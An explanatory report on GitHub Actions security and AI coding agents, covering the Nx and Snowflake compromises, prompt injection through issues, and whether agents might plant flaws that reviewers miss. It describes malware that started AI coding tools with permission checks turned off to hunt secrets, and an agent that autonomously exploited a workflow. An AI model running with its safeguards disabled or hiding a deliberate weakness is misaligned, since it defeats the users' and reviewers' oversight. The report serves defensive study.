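# When AI agents write the build, deployment and permission files that are later used to attack them

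## How build and deployment files grant access

AI coding agents are programs, built on language models, that edit a software project, run commands in it and propose changes to it. Besides ordinary code, they now write the files that automate the project's work, which set when to build and test the software, how to publish it, which servers to create and who may reach them. Once a person or another tool accepts such a file, it determines who can run code with the project's credentials. A flaw in the file may let strangers run code this way, and they can then change the project, send a malicious version to its users, or misuse the agents that work there.

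Many of the public cases involve GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, and its automation service, GitHub Actions. The service can build, test and release software whenever the code changes, a practice called CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery). It follows instructions in text files called workflows, which sit in a folder of the project's repository. Developers can also use files to set up cloud systems, which is called infrastructure as code. A tool such as Terraform reads a description of servers, networks and access rules, then creates them. Workflows are easier to start with because a complete one fits in a dozen lines.

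### A harmless workflow, line by line

The file below checks the style of a project's code. It is shortened from an example in *Lock your GitHub Actions* (van Kemenade, 2026).

```yaml
name: Style check
on: pull_request
permissions: {}
jobs:
  style:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@3d3c42e…    # v7.0.1
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
      - uses: j178/prek-action@44924fe…    # v3.1.0
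```

The `on:` line names the trigger, the event that starts the workflow. Here it is a pull request, a proposed change that maintainers can review before merging. Anyone with an account can open one on a public repository, usually from a fork (their own copy of the project), so strangers can start this workflow by design. Other triggers include a new issue, a comment, and a maintainer pressing a button.

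The `permissions:` line sets what the workflow token can do. GitHub gives every job a short-lived credential, called GITHUB_TOKEN, that lets it act on the repository until the job ends. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2026) lists sixteen kinds of content that the token's permissions cover, most of which a workflow can set to read, write or none. The risks differ a lot. Write access to issues mostly allows spam, while write access to `contents` allows someone to change the code. The empty braces in the example set every permission to none.

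The single job under `jobs:` runs its steps in order on one fresh Linux machine. A step that begins with `uses:` calls an action, a reusable component that GitHub downloads from its author's repository when the workflow runs. A step can instead begin with `run:`, followed by a shell command. The checkout action fetches the project's code, and the setting beneath it stops the action from leaving its credential behind for later steps. The other action runs the style checks listed in the project's own configuration. The string after each @ sign, shortened here, identifies one exact version of the action's code.

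The example uses no secrets, which are stored credentials such as the key that lets a project publish a package. A workflow that needs a secret refers to it by name, as a release workflow would. GitHub's guide to safe workflows, *Secure use*, warns that anyone with write access to a repository can read all the secrets configured there.

### Two triggers that look alike

GitHub has a second trigger for pull requests, `pull_request_target`. It responds to the same events and looks almost the same in a workflow file, but GitHub treats the resulting job very differently.

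Under plain `pull_request`, GitHub runs the copy of the workflow file that comes with the pull request. Because an outsider may have rewritten that copy, GitHub restricts jobs started from forks. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, these jobs get a read-only token and no other secrets, and the project can require approval before they run. Malicious code in the pull request would run on a temporary machine with little to steal.

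When a workflow uses the `pull_request_target` trigger, GitHub takes the workflow file from the project's default branch, and the checkout action also fetches that branch unless the file specifies otherwise. By default, the workflow therefore runs only code the project has already accepted, so GitHub gives it a read/write token and access to secrets. The trigger is meant for tasks such as labeling pull requests from forks, which need write access but don't use the contributor's code.

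Swapping the trigger in the style workflow would therefore do no harm at first, but the workflow would then check code already in the project instead of the proposed change, which would make it useless. The obvious fix, pointing the checkout step at the pull request's code, is dangerous because the next step would then run a stranger's files in a trusted job. The empty permissions line in this file would still limit the damage. Without that line, or if the file passed a secret to the job, the stranger's code would have access to real credentials.

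Security researchers call this a "pwn request". According to GitHub's guide, fetching the code doesn't execute anything; the harm comes from whatever runs afterwards, which may not be an obvious build command. Installing dependencies can be enough, and so can running a tool that reads its configuration from the fetched files, as many style checkers do. The same fault can occur under other triggers that carry credentials, such as one that fires on comments.

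Fiedler and Larson (2026), in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, show how one such workflow can affect other projects. They handle security for the Python Software Foundation and for PyPI, the public index of Python packages. In March 2026, malicious releases of Telnyx and of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, appeared on PyPI after a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner, had exposed an API token. The security company StepSecurity traced the Trivy compromise to a `pull_request_target` workflow that an attacker had exploited three weeks earlier. The attack did not require LiteLLM or Telnyx to have a dangerous trigger in their own workflows.

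### The weaknesses that recur

In *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Fares, Gamage and Baudry (2026) sorted known workflow weaknesses into ten classes. They collected 83 rules from nine static scanners, which look for known weaknesses in a file without running it, and grouped them by purpose. They then sent the result to the scanners' lead maintainers. Five of the nine replied, and all five accepted it. One class, the privileged trigger, covers `pull_request_target` and similar triggers. Three more classes appear repeatedly in the public cases.

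Script injection is a flaw in which an outsider's text becomes part of a command. A workflow can insert details of the triggering event, such as a pull request's title, into a shell command. GitHub inserts the text before the shell starts, so the shell reads it as part of the script. The safe form stores the text in an environment variable, so the shell handles it as data. Both forms give the same output for an ordinary title. Fiedler and Larson describe an April 2026 attack on elementary-data, another PyPI package. One of its workflows put the text of comments straight into a shell script and had a token that could write to the repository. With one crafted comment, an attacker added a malicious file and triggered a release, which the project's own pipeline published.

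Excessive permissions make every other fault worse. They break the rule of least privilege, under which a program or person gets only the access its task needs. Moazen and colleagues examined 12,915 jobs from the most-starred repositories that use GitHub Actions and found that 46.3% were overprivileged. This is partly due to carelessly written files and partly due to GitHub's design, which grants permissions to a whole job, not to individual steps. In one of their examples, one step in a job needs write access to pull requests to post comments. Another step only lists which files have changed, but it gets the same access, so anyone who controlled that step could approve pull requests.

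That neighboring step was `tj-actions/changed-files`, and an attacker gained control of it in March 2025. The attack exploited the third weakness, third-party code that the workflow doesn't fix to a version. Most workflows refer to an action by a tag such as v4, and whoever controls the action's repository can move the tag to different code. The attacker moved several tags to a commit that printed credentials into the logs, affecting an estimated 23,000 repositories. A project could be affected without any change to its own files. The usual defense is to pin each action to a commit hash, as the style workflow does, but a pinned action may itself call others that are not pinned. Lockfiles, which GitHub (2026) made generally available in October, record exact commits for the nested actions as well. They keep the code from changing after review, but the reviewer still has to judge whether it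 was safe in the first place.

The other six classes are mishandled secrets, unverified build outputs, components with known vulnerabilities, outdated actions that break and stop a security check from working, missing security scanning, and conditions that don't do what they appear to do. None of the ten classes covers text that reaches an AI agent. The list was compiled from scanner versions dating from the first half of 2025, so it can include only weaknesses that someone had already written a rule to detect.

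Datadog's *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that 38% of organizations have at least one workflow open to script injection or with a dangerous trigger, and that 71% never pin any action to a hash. Datadog sells a tool that detects these faults, and its 38% figure includes large companies that may have only one bad file. But Datadog also cites an AI-powered campaign, hackerbot-claw, that tried to exploit untrusted input in workflows and ran its own code in more than half of the repositories it targeted.

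### Why reviewers miss them

Fiedler and Larson say that the maintainers in their cases weren't careless, and that "the unsafe version is one line away from the safe one." Reviewers often catch one-line bugs, but a dangerous workflow is harder to catch because much of what makes it dangerous is outside the change they are reading.

Some access is set in the repository's settings. If a workflow has no permissions line, its token carries the repository's default, which can include write access to most things. A reviewer would have to notice that the line is missing and then look up the default on a different page of the site. GitHub (2026) also placed the rules about who may start a workflow, and by which events, in a settings section. Experienced teams misjudge how settings and files interact. Cloud Posse wrote its *Security Update* after an outside researcher reported a weak workflow. The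 company had long required a maintainer's approval before pull requests could start workflows, and it writes that it is easy to assume this protection extends to `pull_request_target`.

The access a workflow file grants also depends on platform defaults, which change. A reviewer relying on rules learned two years ago could therefore misread a file that has not changed. The workflow token originally had full read and write access except on pull requests from forks, and finer control came only in 2021 (GitHub, 2023). GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced that from December 8, 2025 the `pull_request_target` trigger would always take the workflow from the default branch. Before that, an old and vulnerable copy on another branch could still run. In June 2026 the checkout action began to refuse the most common unsafe fetches from forks,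 but this does not cover every case, such as code that a workflow downloads with other commands, or comment-triggered workflows (GitHub, 2026). Socket, a security company, points out that workflows on a floating tag would receive the protection automatically, while those pinned to an exact commit, as projects had been advised to do, would have to upgrade. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) set a date for blocking the trigger in public repositories unless a policy allows it; private repositories are exempt.

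Mozilla's *GitHub/Repository Security/GitHub Workflows & Actions* tells reviewers to read the scripts that a workflow calls as well as the workflow, and says reviewers should know the security issues. GitHub lets a project require a designated person's approval for any change to the workflow folder. That helps, but a rule for that folder alone doesn't require the person's approval for changes to build scripts that the workflow runs from other folders.

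Testing doesn't fill the gap, because a workflow can work and still be unsafe. A job with too little access fails with an error message, and somebody adds the missing permission, but a job with too much access passes. Fares and colleagues found an example in a popular repository of free programming books, where a condition was written over several lines. GitHub converts the condition into text, and any non-empty text counts as true, so the job always runs, even when the condition evaluates to "false". An AI agent that keeps editing a workflow until it passes gets the same one-sided feedback as a human developer, and probably repeats the cycle more often.

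### Mistake, manipulation and intent

An agent can write an insecure file by mistake, because someone misled it, or on purpose. The finished file may be identical in all three cases, so the file alone is rarely enough to tell which one happened.

Models learn from public code, and the figures above suggest that much of it grants too many permissions or leaves dependencies unpinned, so agents very likely make the same mistakes at times. In the Nx incident of August 2025, such a mistake in an AI-written workflow let attackers steal a publishing token. Scanners and knowledgeable reviewers have a decent chance of catching these mistakes, which tend to follow known patterns.

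Prompt injection is text placed where an AI agent will read it and written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Such text in an issue, a web page or a dependency's documentation might lead an agent to weaken a file it is editing. An investigator needs a record of what the agent read to establish that this happened, and the remedy is to protect the writing agent from what it reads. Prompt injection can also happen after the file is finished. For example, an agent or a person might write a workflow that passes strangers' issues to a second agent that holds a token. The workflow is then an ordinary mistake that an attacker exploits through prompt injection, and the remedy is to give it fewer permissions or a narrower trigger.

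A weakness would be deliberate if the agent meant to create it, without an outsider's instruction or a misunderstanding of the task. Most public cases involve mistakes or prompt injection. A bad file is weak evidence of intent because many people write the same bad file by accident. Better evidence would be a record of the agent's reasoning, or repeated trials in which it left the weakness in only when it expected no review. The possibility of intent still affects how to design review, because an author who wanted a flaw to survive could put it in a setting, a default or a neighboring script, where reviewers seldom look.

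## Nx, August 2025: an AI-written workflow and a stolen publishing token

Nx is an open-source build tool for JavaScript projects, maintained by a company of the same name. Developers install it from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, about six million times a week by the company's count. In August 2025 an attacker used a pull request, which anyone with a GitHub account could open, to exploit a new workflow in the Nx repository and steal the token that let the project publish on npm. The attacker then released malicious versions of Nx that copied credentials from users' machines. An earlier pull request, which added the workflow, carried a label from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

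### August 21 to 26

Nx's security advisory gives the fullest timeline. OSV, a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, includes the advisory's text in its entry *MAL-2025-41436* (2025). All times here are US Eastern.

The team merged the workflow, which checked that pull request titles followed the project's format, at 4:31 PM on Thursday, August 21. It used the `pull_request_target` trigger and pasted each title straight into a shell command, which allowed script injection. The best-known warning about this trigger is not to run the contributor's code. A title doesn't look like code, so a reviewer who remembered only that warning could easily have approved the file.

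At 10:48 that evening, a security researcher, Adnan Khan, posted on X that the workflow had an injection flaw. Gooding (2025), in *Nx Investigation Reveals GitHub Actions Workflow Exploit Led to npm Token Theft*, says that such public warnings press a project to act quickly, but that this one also gave attackers a head start because it explained how to use the flaw to steal an npm token. Nx acted the next day. It had an email address for private reports, but it did not publish a security policy pointing researchers there until after the attack.

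The team saw the post at 3:17 PM on August 22. After what the advisory calls a cursory review, it removed the workflow from the main branch at 3:45 PM, about 23 hours after merging it.

The attack came two days later, on Sunday, August 24. Shortly after 5 PM, the attacker opened a pull request against an old branch that still contained the workflow. The pull request gave the attacker a workflow token, which they used to start an altered version of the project's publishing workflow. That run sent the npm token to an outside server. By 5:11 PM the attacker had deleted the record of the run. The team learned this on August 27, when it reviewed GitHub's audit logs.

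The first malicious versions appeared on npm at 6:32 PM on Tuesday, August 26, and more followed over the next two hours. A user reported the problem in a GitHub issue at 8:30 PM. A team member noticed it at 9:58 PM, and npm removed most of the affected versions at 10:44 PM.

*S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's post-mortem for Nx, puts the exposure at four hours. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025) puts it at about five hours and twenty minutes. But in Snyk's own timeline, npm removed the packages after four hours and twelve minutes, and the longer figure matches the time until the last entry, when Nx's publishing access ended. Neither figure includes two companion packages, `@nx/key` and `@nx/enterprise-cloud`, which stayed up until 6:20 the next morning.

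### The evidence that an agent wrote the workflow

The main evidence that AI wrote the workflow is the label "Generated with Claude Code." Houwing (2025) quotes it in *GitHub Actions learnings from the recent nx hack*, and a personal blog post, *Analysis of the NPM s1ngularity attack*, places it on the pull request that introduced the workflow. The security company Snyk is more cautious, writing that the contribution "is estimated to have been generated by Claude Code" without explaining the estimate. Nx's post-mortem doesn't discuss who or what wrote the file, and mentions AI tools only as something the malware tried to use.

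The label makes it likely that Claude Code drafted much or all of the change. It doesn't show what the developer asked for, whether someone edited the file afterwards, or who read it before the merge. The developer may have asked for the dangerous trigger by name, or may have asked only for a check of pull request titles and left the agent to choose the trigger. Strumpflohner writes that all pull requests need approval from one or more designated owners, so somebody presumably approved this one, but we don't know how closely they read it.

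Houwing infers that none of the people involved knew the dangers, and the advisory gives this some support. When the warning arrived, the team understood that a title could run commands but did not see how this could expose secrets.

Nothing in the public account suggests that the agent created the flaw deliberately or that an outsider had misled it. Script injection was a common fault in workflows long before agents wrote them. One incident can't show whether Claude Code was more likely than the developer to make this mistake. But a file with a well-documented fault, apparently written by an agent, passed mandatory owner approval at a widely used project.

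### Three conditions that each looked tolerable

Strumpflohner lists three conditions that made the theft possible: the flawed title check, an old default that gave workflow tokens write access, and a publishing workflow that a program could start remotely.

The attacker could get in through the title check. The team underestimated this risk because Nx had not given the check any secrets and the workflow seemed to contain nothing worth stealing, but they had overlooked the workflow token.

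That token had write access to the repository because Nx still had GitHub's original default setting. GitHub made the default read-only for new repositories in February 2023 but left existing ones unchanged. Protection rules on the main branch and other important branches kept an attacker with the token from changing Nx's released code directly, but they could still create new branches and start other workflows.

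Maintainers could start the publishing workflow manually to release test versions of pull requests. A program can also start such a workflow through GitHub's API and choose the branch. GitHub then uses that branch's copy of the workflow file, which may differ from the one the maintainers reviewed. GitHub withheld the npm token from forks, and the jobs ran only in repositories that Nx owned. These checks work against an outsider working from a fork, but they did not stop this attacker, who was using a token that belonged to the Nx repository.

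Another weakness, according to Houwing, was that Nx stored the npm token as a repository secret, which any workflow in the repository could request from any branch. GitHub also lets a project attach a secret to a protected environment, so that only certain branches can use it and a person has to approve each use. Houwing writes that Nx appeared to have made this change by early September.

The attack needed all three conditions to work in this form. One extra line in the title check, setting its permissions to none as the style-check workflow in the previous section does, would have overridden the old default and left the token unable to start anything. But the conditions were spread across a new file, a settings page and an older file that the pull request didn't touch, and the owner who approved the title check would have had only the new file on screen. To judge the risk, the owner would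 have had to ask what else in the repository a write token could trigger, which few people ask about a workflow that checks titles.

### The copies on other branches

Nx had removed the flawed workflow from its main branch two days before the attacker used it. A repository can have many branches, each with its own copy of the project's files. In August 2025, `pull_request_target` took the workflow from whichever branch the pull request proposed to change, and the person opening the pull request picks that branch. One forgotten branch with the old file was therefore enough. (GitHub's default-branch rule of December 2025 has since closed this route.)

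The team worked this out on August 27, reproduced the attack at 2:50 PM and had updated all the outdated branches by 3:14 PM. GitHub Security Lab, GitHub's security research group, also reported that the original fix was insufficient because the vulnerable file remained on two branches, one for the 21.4 release line and one for the website. In its undated advisory, the lab mentions that publishing Nx packages already required two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), a rule Nx introduced at 11:57 AM on August 27. At least two copies of the file were therefore still in place about thirteen hours after npm had removed the main packages.

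A security scan may have added to the team's confidence. At 3:52 PM on August 22, seven minutes after removing the workflow, Nx turned on CodeQL, GitHub's static scanner, which reported no critical vulnerabilities. By then the main branch no longer contained the flaw, so a clean result there didn't show that the other branches were safe. Houwing notes that projects had to turn on CodeQL's checks for workflow files explicitly, and the advisory doesn't make clear whether Nx had done so by then.

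### What the malicious packages did

Installing a malicious version started a script that collected GitHub and npm tokens and other credentials, then uploaded them to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. Some victims had no project that used Nx, but they had Nx Console, an extension for the editor VS Code. At the time, when they opened the editor, the extension installed the newest version of Nx just to check its version number, and this started the script.

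The script also looked for three AI tools on the victim's machine: Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with the usual permission checks turned off and prompted it to list files that might contain something valuable. Snyk believes this is one of the first documented cases of malware using AI assistants in this way.

*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, found that the AI search succeeded in getting data out in under a quarter of cases. Wiz examined leaked data from over a thousand victims, about half of whom had at least one of the three tools. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received, and Gemini's default limits on which folders it can read blocked almost a quarter of the requests to it. In many other cases, the tool searched only Nx's own folder and returned harmless files. The 20,000 files that leaked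 contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets.

The conventional part of the script did much more damage. Wiz reports that over 1,700 users had secrets leaked, and that more than 2,000 distinct secrets were confirmed as working. Attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public, and these contained thousands more valid credentials. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked on the morning of August 28, more than 24 hours after GitHub had taken down the repositories that exposed them. Removing the malicious packages stopped new infections, but attackers could still use the stolen credentials until someone revoked them.

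Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes a case in which one such token led to the destruction of an unnamed company's cloud systems. An employee opened an editor with Nx Console installed, and the malware stole the employee's GitHub token. Two days later, a group that Google tracks as UNC6426 was searching the company's GitHub environment, where it obtained the credentials of a service account, an account meant for programs.

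The group used that account to get into Amazon Web Services (AWS), where the company ran its production systems. The company had set up AWS to trust its GitHub workflows and issue them temporary credentials, a common arrangement that avoids storing a cloud password. But the AWS role these workflows used, which judging by its name was for deploying infrastructure as code, was allowed to create other roles. The group used it to create one with full administrator access, less than 72 hours after the first theft. The group then read stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's internal repositories public. The company detected the intrusion on the third day and removed the group's access.

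Much as in the Nx repository, automation had more access than its task required, and no one noticed the excess until someone stole a credential. Google recommends least privilege for these roles, and a second person's approval before anyone can use high-risk powers such as creating roles. Google doesn't say in its account who configured the role, so the case is not evidence about AI-written cloud files.

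### Nx's conclusion, and what it changed

Nx already had regular security audits, two-factor authentication on maintainers' accounts, protected branches and mandatory owner approval. Strumpflohner concludes that reviews and automated checks will sometimes miss things, and that "the impact must be limited even in those cases." In this account, the critical mistake was that anyone who gained access to the repository's trusted environment could also publish to npm.

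This is arguably too easy on the review, because the flaw was obvious and of a known kind. Houwing points out that GitHub's code scanning, which is free for public repositories, would have detected it if Nx had enabled the checks for workflows. A warning before the merge would probably have been enough to get the title check fixed with very little effort.

That seems right about this file, but it doesn't defeat the general argument. The next flaw might be one that no scanner has a rule for, and while the old default and the manual start remained, any similar flaw in another workflow could have let an attacker reach the same npm token. Detecting the flaw also didn't protect Nx. It received an accurate public warning within hours and acted on it the next day, but it was still open to attack because it had misjudged what the flaw exposed and where the file still existed. Limits on publishing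 would have helped despite those errors.

The table lists the main changes Nx made after the August 2025 attack. The right-hand column is a judgment about how each would have affected the attack, and Nx itself doesn't make all of these claims.

| Change | Likely effect on the August attack |
|---|---|
| Publish through npm's trusted publishing, without a stored token | No long-lived npm token to steal |
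| Require manual 2FA approval for each release | A person would have had to approve the malicious versions |
| Scan proposed changes with CodeQL | Probably a warning about the title check before the merge |
| Update all outdated branches | No leftover copy of the workflow to exploit |
| Check the origin of Nx before Nx Console runs the latest version | Far fewer infections through the editor |
| Require approval before outside contributors' pull requests start workflows | Probably little |

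Houwing thinks the kind of approval in the last row might have let a maintainer spot the attack in time. But GitHub's approval rule did not hold back workflows that used `pull_request_target`, the same gap that surprised Cloud Posse, though it does protect against other attacks. Neither of Nx's published lists includes switching the old read/write default to read-only. Nx may well have done this without mentioning it, since the post-mortem advises readers to check their own setting.

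Gooding reports that Nx moved all its packages to trusted publishing within 24 hours. The system was less than a month old at the time. Maintainers tell npm in advance which workflow may publish their packages, and npm then accepts a short-lived credential from that workflow instead of a stored token. Each release also gets provenance, a signed record of where and how it was built. The malicious versions of August 2025 had no provenance, so the team knew they hadn't come from its own pipeline, but npm still allowed people to install them.

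Trusted publishing proves which workflow published a package, but that workflow may have been running an attacker's code. In August 2025 the attacker had already run an altered publishing workflow inside the Nx repository, so trusted publishing alone might not have been enough. Manual approval is probably the stronger of the two controls, and later attacks support this view. In May 2026, attackers used the trusted-publishing connection of TanStack, another JavaScript project, to publish 84 malicious versions of its packages. Hsu reports in *Postmortem* that these versions carried valid provenance and that users could not tell them from real releases. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reported another compromised package with valid provenance in September.

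### The second compromise, in May 2026

The TanStack attack also reached Nx. On May 11, 2026, an Nx contributor working in a repository outside the company installed one of the malicious packages, which stole the contributor's GitHub token. A week later, the attacker published a malicious version of Nx Console under that contributor's name.

By then Nx required a second person to approve releases from its main repositories, but it had not extended the rule to Nx Console, where any core contributor could publish alone. Hsu calls this an oversight. The main Nx packages were unaffected, which fits the idea that approval limits damage, although it isn't clear from the post-mortem whether the attacker tried to publish them.

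Another safeguard had failed unnoticed. The outside repository was set to block packages less than seven days old, and the malicious package was 77 minutes old. But the repository also specified a version of its package manager that was too old to support the setting and ignored it without a warning, so anyone reading the configuration file would have thought the protection was active.

A maintainer caught the attack by chance when they saw a routine email about a release that nobody had planned. The malicious extension was available for less than 20 minutes on Microsoft's marketplace and for 36 minutes on Open VSX, an alternative marketplace. Microsoft counted 28 installs, while Nx's own data showed about 6,000 activations. Nx had not reconciled the two figures when it published the post-mortem.

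Nx Console releases now need approval from someone other than the person who started them. Nx has also pinned the actions in all its repositories to exact commits, and it monitors GitHub's audit log for suspicious events such as deleted workflow runs. This monitoring could have helped in 2025, because the log showed that the attacker had deleted a run of the publishing workflow on August 24, two days before the first malicious package appeared.

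Nx also has instructions for using AI to review pull requests. In the copy listed as Tessl's *review-pr*, the review has four parts, one of which covers security. The agent saves its findings as a draft without posting them. It can read and run the proposed code only inside an isolated sandbox that never receives credentials, so a malicious pull request that misled the agent could not steal a token from the sandbox.

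## Snowflake, June 2026: an AI-assisted edit that removed a safe pattern

The flaw at Snowflake, a company that sells cloud databases, came from an edit to an existing workflow, rather than from a new workflow as at Nx. The workflow had handled strangers' text safely until the edit removed the protection. The workflow file was in the public repository of the company's .NET connector, a library that lets programs written for Microsoft's .NET platform use Snowflake's databases. Snowflake merged the edit on June 18, 2026, in a pull request titled "Update jira workflows." After that, anyone who opened an issue in the repository could run commands in the workflow's job and take its credentials.

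The security company Wiz (2026) reports that its automated agent found the flaw five days later and used it to get into Jira, Snowflake's internal system for tracking work. Wiz first attributed the flaw to an AI tool, GitHub's Copilot Autofix, but withdrew that claim within hours. The pull request was AI-assisted, because Autofix changed another file in it, but a person probably wrote the unsafe line.

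### What the edit changed

The workflow started whenever someone opened an issue, and it apparently created a matching ticket in Jira. To do this it had to pass along the issue's title, which could be any text a stranger typed.

The old version stored the title in an environment variable, which is the safe way to handle text from outsiders, and passed it to jq, a program that writes data in a standard format. The new version pasted the title between quotation marks in a shell command, which allowed script injection. It then ran the text through sed, a text-editing program, to try to escape any quotation marks, that is, to mark them as ordinary characters.

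The escaping came too late because GitHub inserted the title into the script before the shell started. A quotation mark in the title can end the quoted text early, and the shell then reads whatever follows as commands. The sed command that does the escaping runs later in the same script, so it can only escape text that the shell has already interpreted.

Whoever wrote the new line evidently knew that quotation marks in a title could cause trouble, though they may have been thinking of garbled tickets rather than attackers. The escaping arguably made the risk harder for a reviewer to notice than a bare insertion would have, because someone skimming the change would see code to clean the title and could reasonably assume that it dealt with the risk. GitHub had published guidance warning against this pattern in July 2025, about a month before the line was written, according to The Next Web's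 *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* (2026).

The old code, an environment variable followed by a call to jq, looked like a slightly roundabout way to build a message rather than a security measure, so a person or an agent tidying the file could remove it without knowing its purpose. Wiz similarly concludes that teams can lose a protection when nothing enforces the safer form. A comment next to those lines might have helped, but a check that rejected the unsafe form would have been better because it doesn't depend on anyone reading a comment.

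The removal may also have been hard to see. On Hacker News, a discussion forum for programmers, a user named vultour couldn't find a commit (a single saved set of changes) that removed the safe lines. The commit that added the unsafe line left the environment variables in place, and a later merge of the main branch into the pull request didn't show their removal either. Yet the full comparison between the pull request and the main branch showed them gone. Lines can disappear this way when someone resolves a conflict between two versions of a file, but nobody has confirmed that this happened here. If vultour's reading is right, a reviewer going through the pull request commit by commit would have seen the unsafe line added but not the safe lines removed.

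### A condition that was true for everyone

The job also had a condition that looked like an access check. It allowed the job to run if the event concerned an issue and the author of the pull request was not a certain bot. But an event about a new issue contains no pull request, so the author field is empty and never matches the bot's name. The condition was therefore true for every user on GitHub. Fares and colleagues' list of workflow weaknesses has a class for misleading conditions like this one.

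Wiz doesn't say whether the condition predates the edit, and the changed lines it published don't include the condition. If the condition was older, it did little harm while the workflow handled titles safely.

The condition was probably meant to stop automated notices from turning into tickets, although Wiz calls it an open "security gate". Even if it had worked, it would have kept out only one bot. The workflow existed to take issues from the public, so strangers were presumably supposed to be able to start it, and the danger came from what the job did with their text. A reviewer could still mistake the condition for access control at a glance, because it checks a user's name.

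Tighter GitHub permissions wouldn't have prevented this theft. The permissions line that would have protected Nx covers only GitHub's own token, and the valuable credential at Snowflake was a Jira token passed to the workflow as a secret. Wiz reports that this token could read projects across Snowflake's engineering, security compliance and bug bounty work. (A bug bounty program pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities, so its records may describe unfixed flaws.) A job that files tickets presumably needs little access beyond creating them. But Snowflake would have set the token's permissions in Jira, so a reviewer reading the workflow would have seen the secret's name but not what the token could access.

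### Who wrote the unsafe line

Wiz published its findings on August 17, 2026. The original post said an AI autofix commit had created the flaw, and most of the press repeated the claim. The evidence was a line in the merged commit that listed "Copilot Autofix powered by AI" among the co-authors.

According to The Next Web, the claim lasted about eight hours. The Hacker News, a security news site unrelated to the forum, examined the individual commits behind the merge and found that Copilot's commit had changed a different workflow in the same pull request. The unsafe line came from a commit dated August 25, 2025, which GitHub's records attribute to a Snowflake engineer.

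The confusion arose because Snowflake squash-merged the pull request. A squash merge combines all of a pull request's commits into one and lists the contributors to any of them as co-authors. The co-author line correctly showed that Copilot had contributed to the pull request, but it couldn't show which lines Copilot wrote or who accepted them.

After an internal review, GitHub rejected Wiz's version. It attributed the flawed changes to a person and denied that Copilot Autofix had written or reviewed any of them. Wiz corrected its post the same evening, and it now reads, "It's unclear whether the code-change was AI-assisted." In ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw*, Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, went further and conceded that Copilot did not create the lines that caused the vulnerability. Luttwak added that "just looking at co-authors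 of the PR is not enough" to tell human work from AI work.

The engineer could still have used an AI assistant that left no label, and GitHub's review could presumably rule out only GitHub's own tools. But there is no evidence that this happened, and developers have been writing this kind of bug by hand for years.

The label in the Nx case is better evidence than Snowflake's co-author line, because it applied to the whole pull request that introduced the flawed workflow. The Snowflake mix-up also shows that co-author lines are an unreliable measure of how much code agents write. A count based on them would include Snowflake's flaw as an AI-written change and miss any commit in which a developer pasted in an assistant's code without saying so.

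Wiz also had commercial reasons to favor its first version of the story. It sells security products, and the post advertised a Wiz AI agent that had beaten a rival's AI. Wiz's owner, Google, competes with Microsoft, which owns GitHub and Copilot. These interests don't make the technical finding wrong, and Snowflake confirmed the vulnerability. But the post's most attention-grabbing claim was wrong, and outside readers, not Wiz, found the mistake.

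### The scan that raised no alert

GitHub Advanced Security, GitHub's set of security tools, scanned the final version of the pull request before the merge. Wiz writes that the scan processed the vulnerable workflow but did not flag the flaw.

Wiz also claims in its corrected post that Copilot checked the merged change and found no problems. GitHub denies that Copilot Autofix reviewed the code. The Next Web concludes that the two statements cannot both be true, and that only GitHub has the logs that would show which is correct.

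The two companies may disagree more about wording than about facts. GitHub's documentation describes Autofix as a tool that suggests fixes for alerts from CodeQL, the static scanner that Nx also used. If CodeQL raised no alert about the unsafe line, Autofix had nothing to respond to, and GitHub could truthfully say that Autofix never reviewed it. Others have also conflated the two tools. *Wiz AI Agent Finds Critical Snowflake GitHub Repo Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) describes the scan as one that uses Autofix. The summary in *AI Agent Exploits Vulnerability Missed by GitHub Copilot in Snowflake Repository* (OECD, 2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, records the miss as a failure by Autofix. GitHub's reported reply doesn't dispute the narrower point that its scanner processed the file and raised no alert about the injection.

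It isn't clear why the scanner missed it. CodeQL has a rule for this pattern, and GitHub Security Lab used that rule to find an almost identical flaw in another project, where a workflow also put issue titles into a shell command. Snowflake seems to have turned on scanning for workflows, since Autofix responds to alerts and had fixed the neighboring workflow. Two possible explanations, both guesses, are that Snowflake had not enabled the script injection rule, or that the scanner treated the always-true condition as a real access check.

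Snowflake seems to have had GitHub's code scanning enabled for workflows, but the unsafe line got through even though the flaw was of a well-known type. A reviewer who saw that the scanner had flagged one file but not the other might even have trusted the second file more. This makes scanning look like a less secure lesson to draw from Nx, although Houwing is still likely to be right that it would have caught the Nx flaw if the project had enabled it for workflows.

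Wiz recommends that pull requests written by AI get the same static analysis and scrutiny as human code. That's sensible, but in this case the static analysis ran and the author was probably human. Wiz's own agent did flag the file when it scanned Snowflake's repositories, so an automated tool could detect the flaw. Wiz doesn't report how often its agent raises false alarms, which a team would need to know before using such a tool to check every merge.

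### From the mistake to the discovery

The agent, called Red Agent, was scanning Snowflake's public repositories on June 23 under the company's disclosure program on HackerOne, where outside researchers may test companies' systems and report what they find. After flagging the workflow, it tested the flaw by opening an issue. The first attempt failed, but the agent worked out the cause from the error message, changed the text and tried again. It received the Jira credentials within seconds.

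Wiz says all this happened without human intervention, but elsewhere in the same post it uses "we" for whoever wrote the issue title and fixed the failed attempt. That makes it a little hard to tell how much the agent did alone. Coding agents now routinely use error messages to correct failed attempts, so the claim is plausible.

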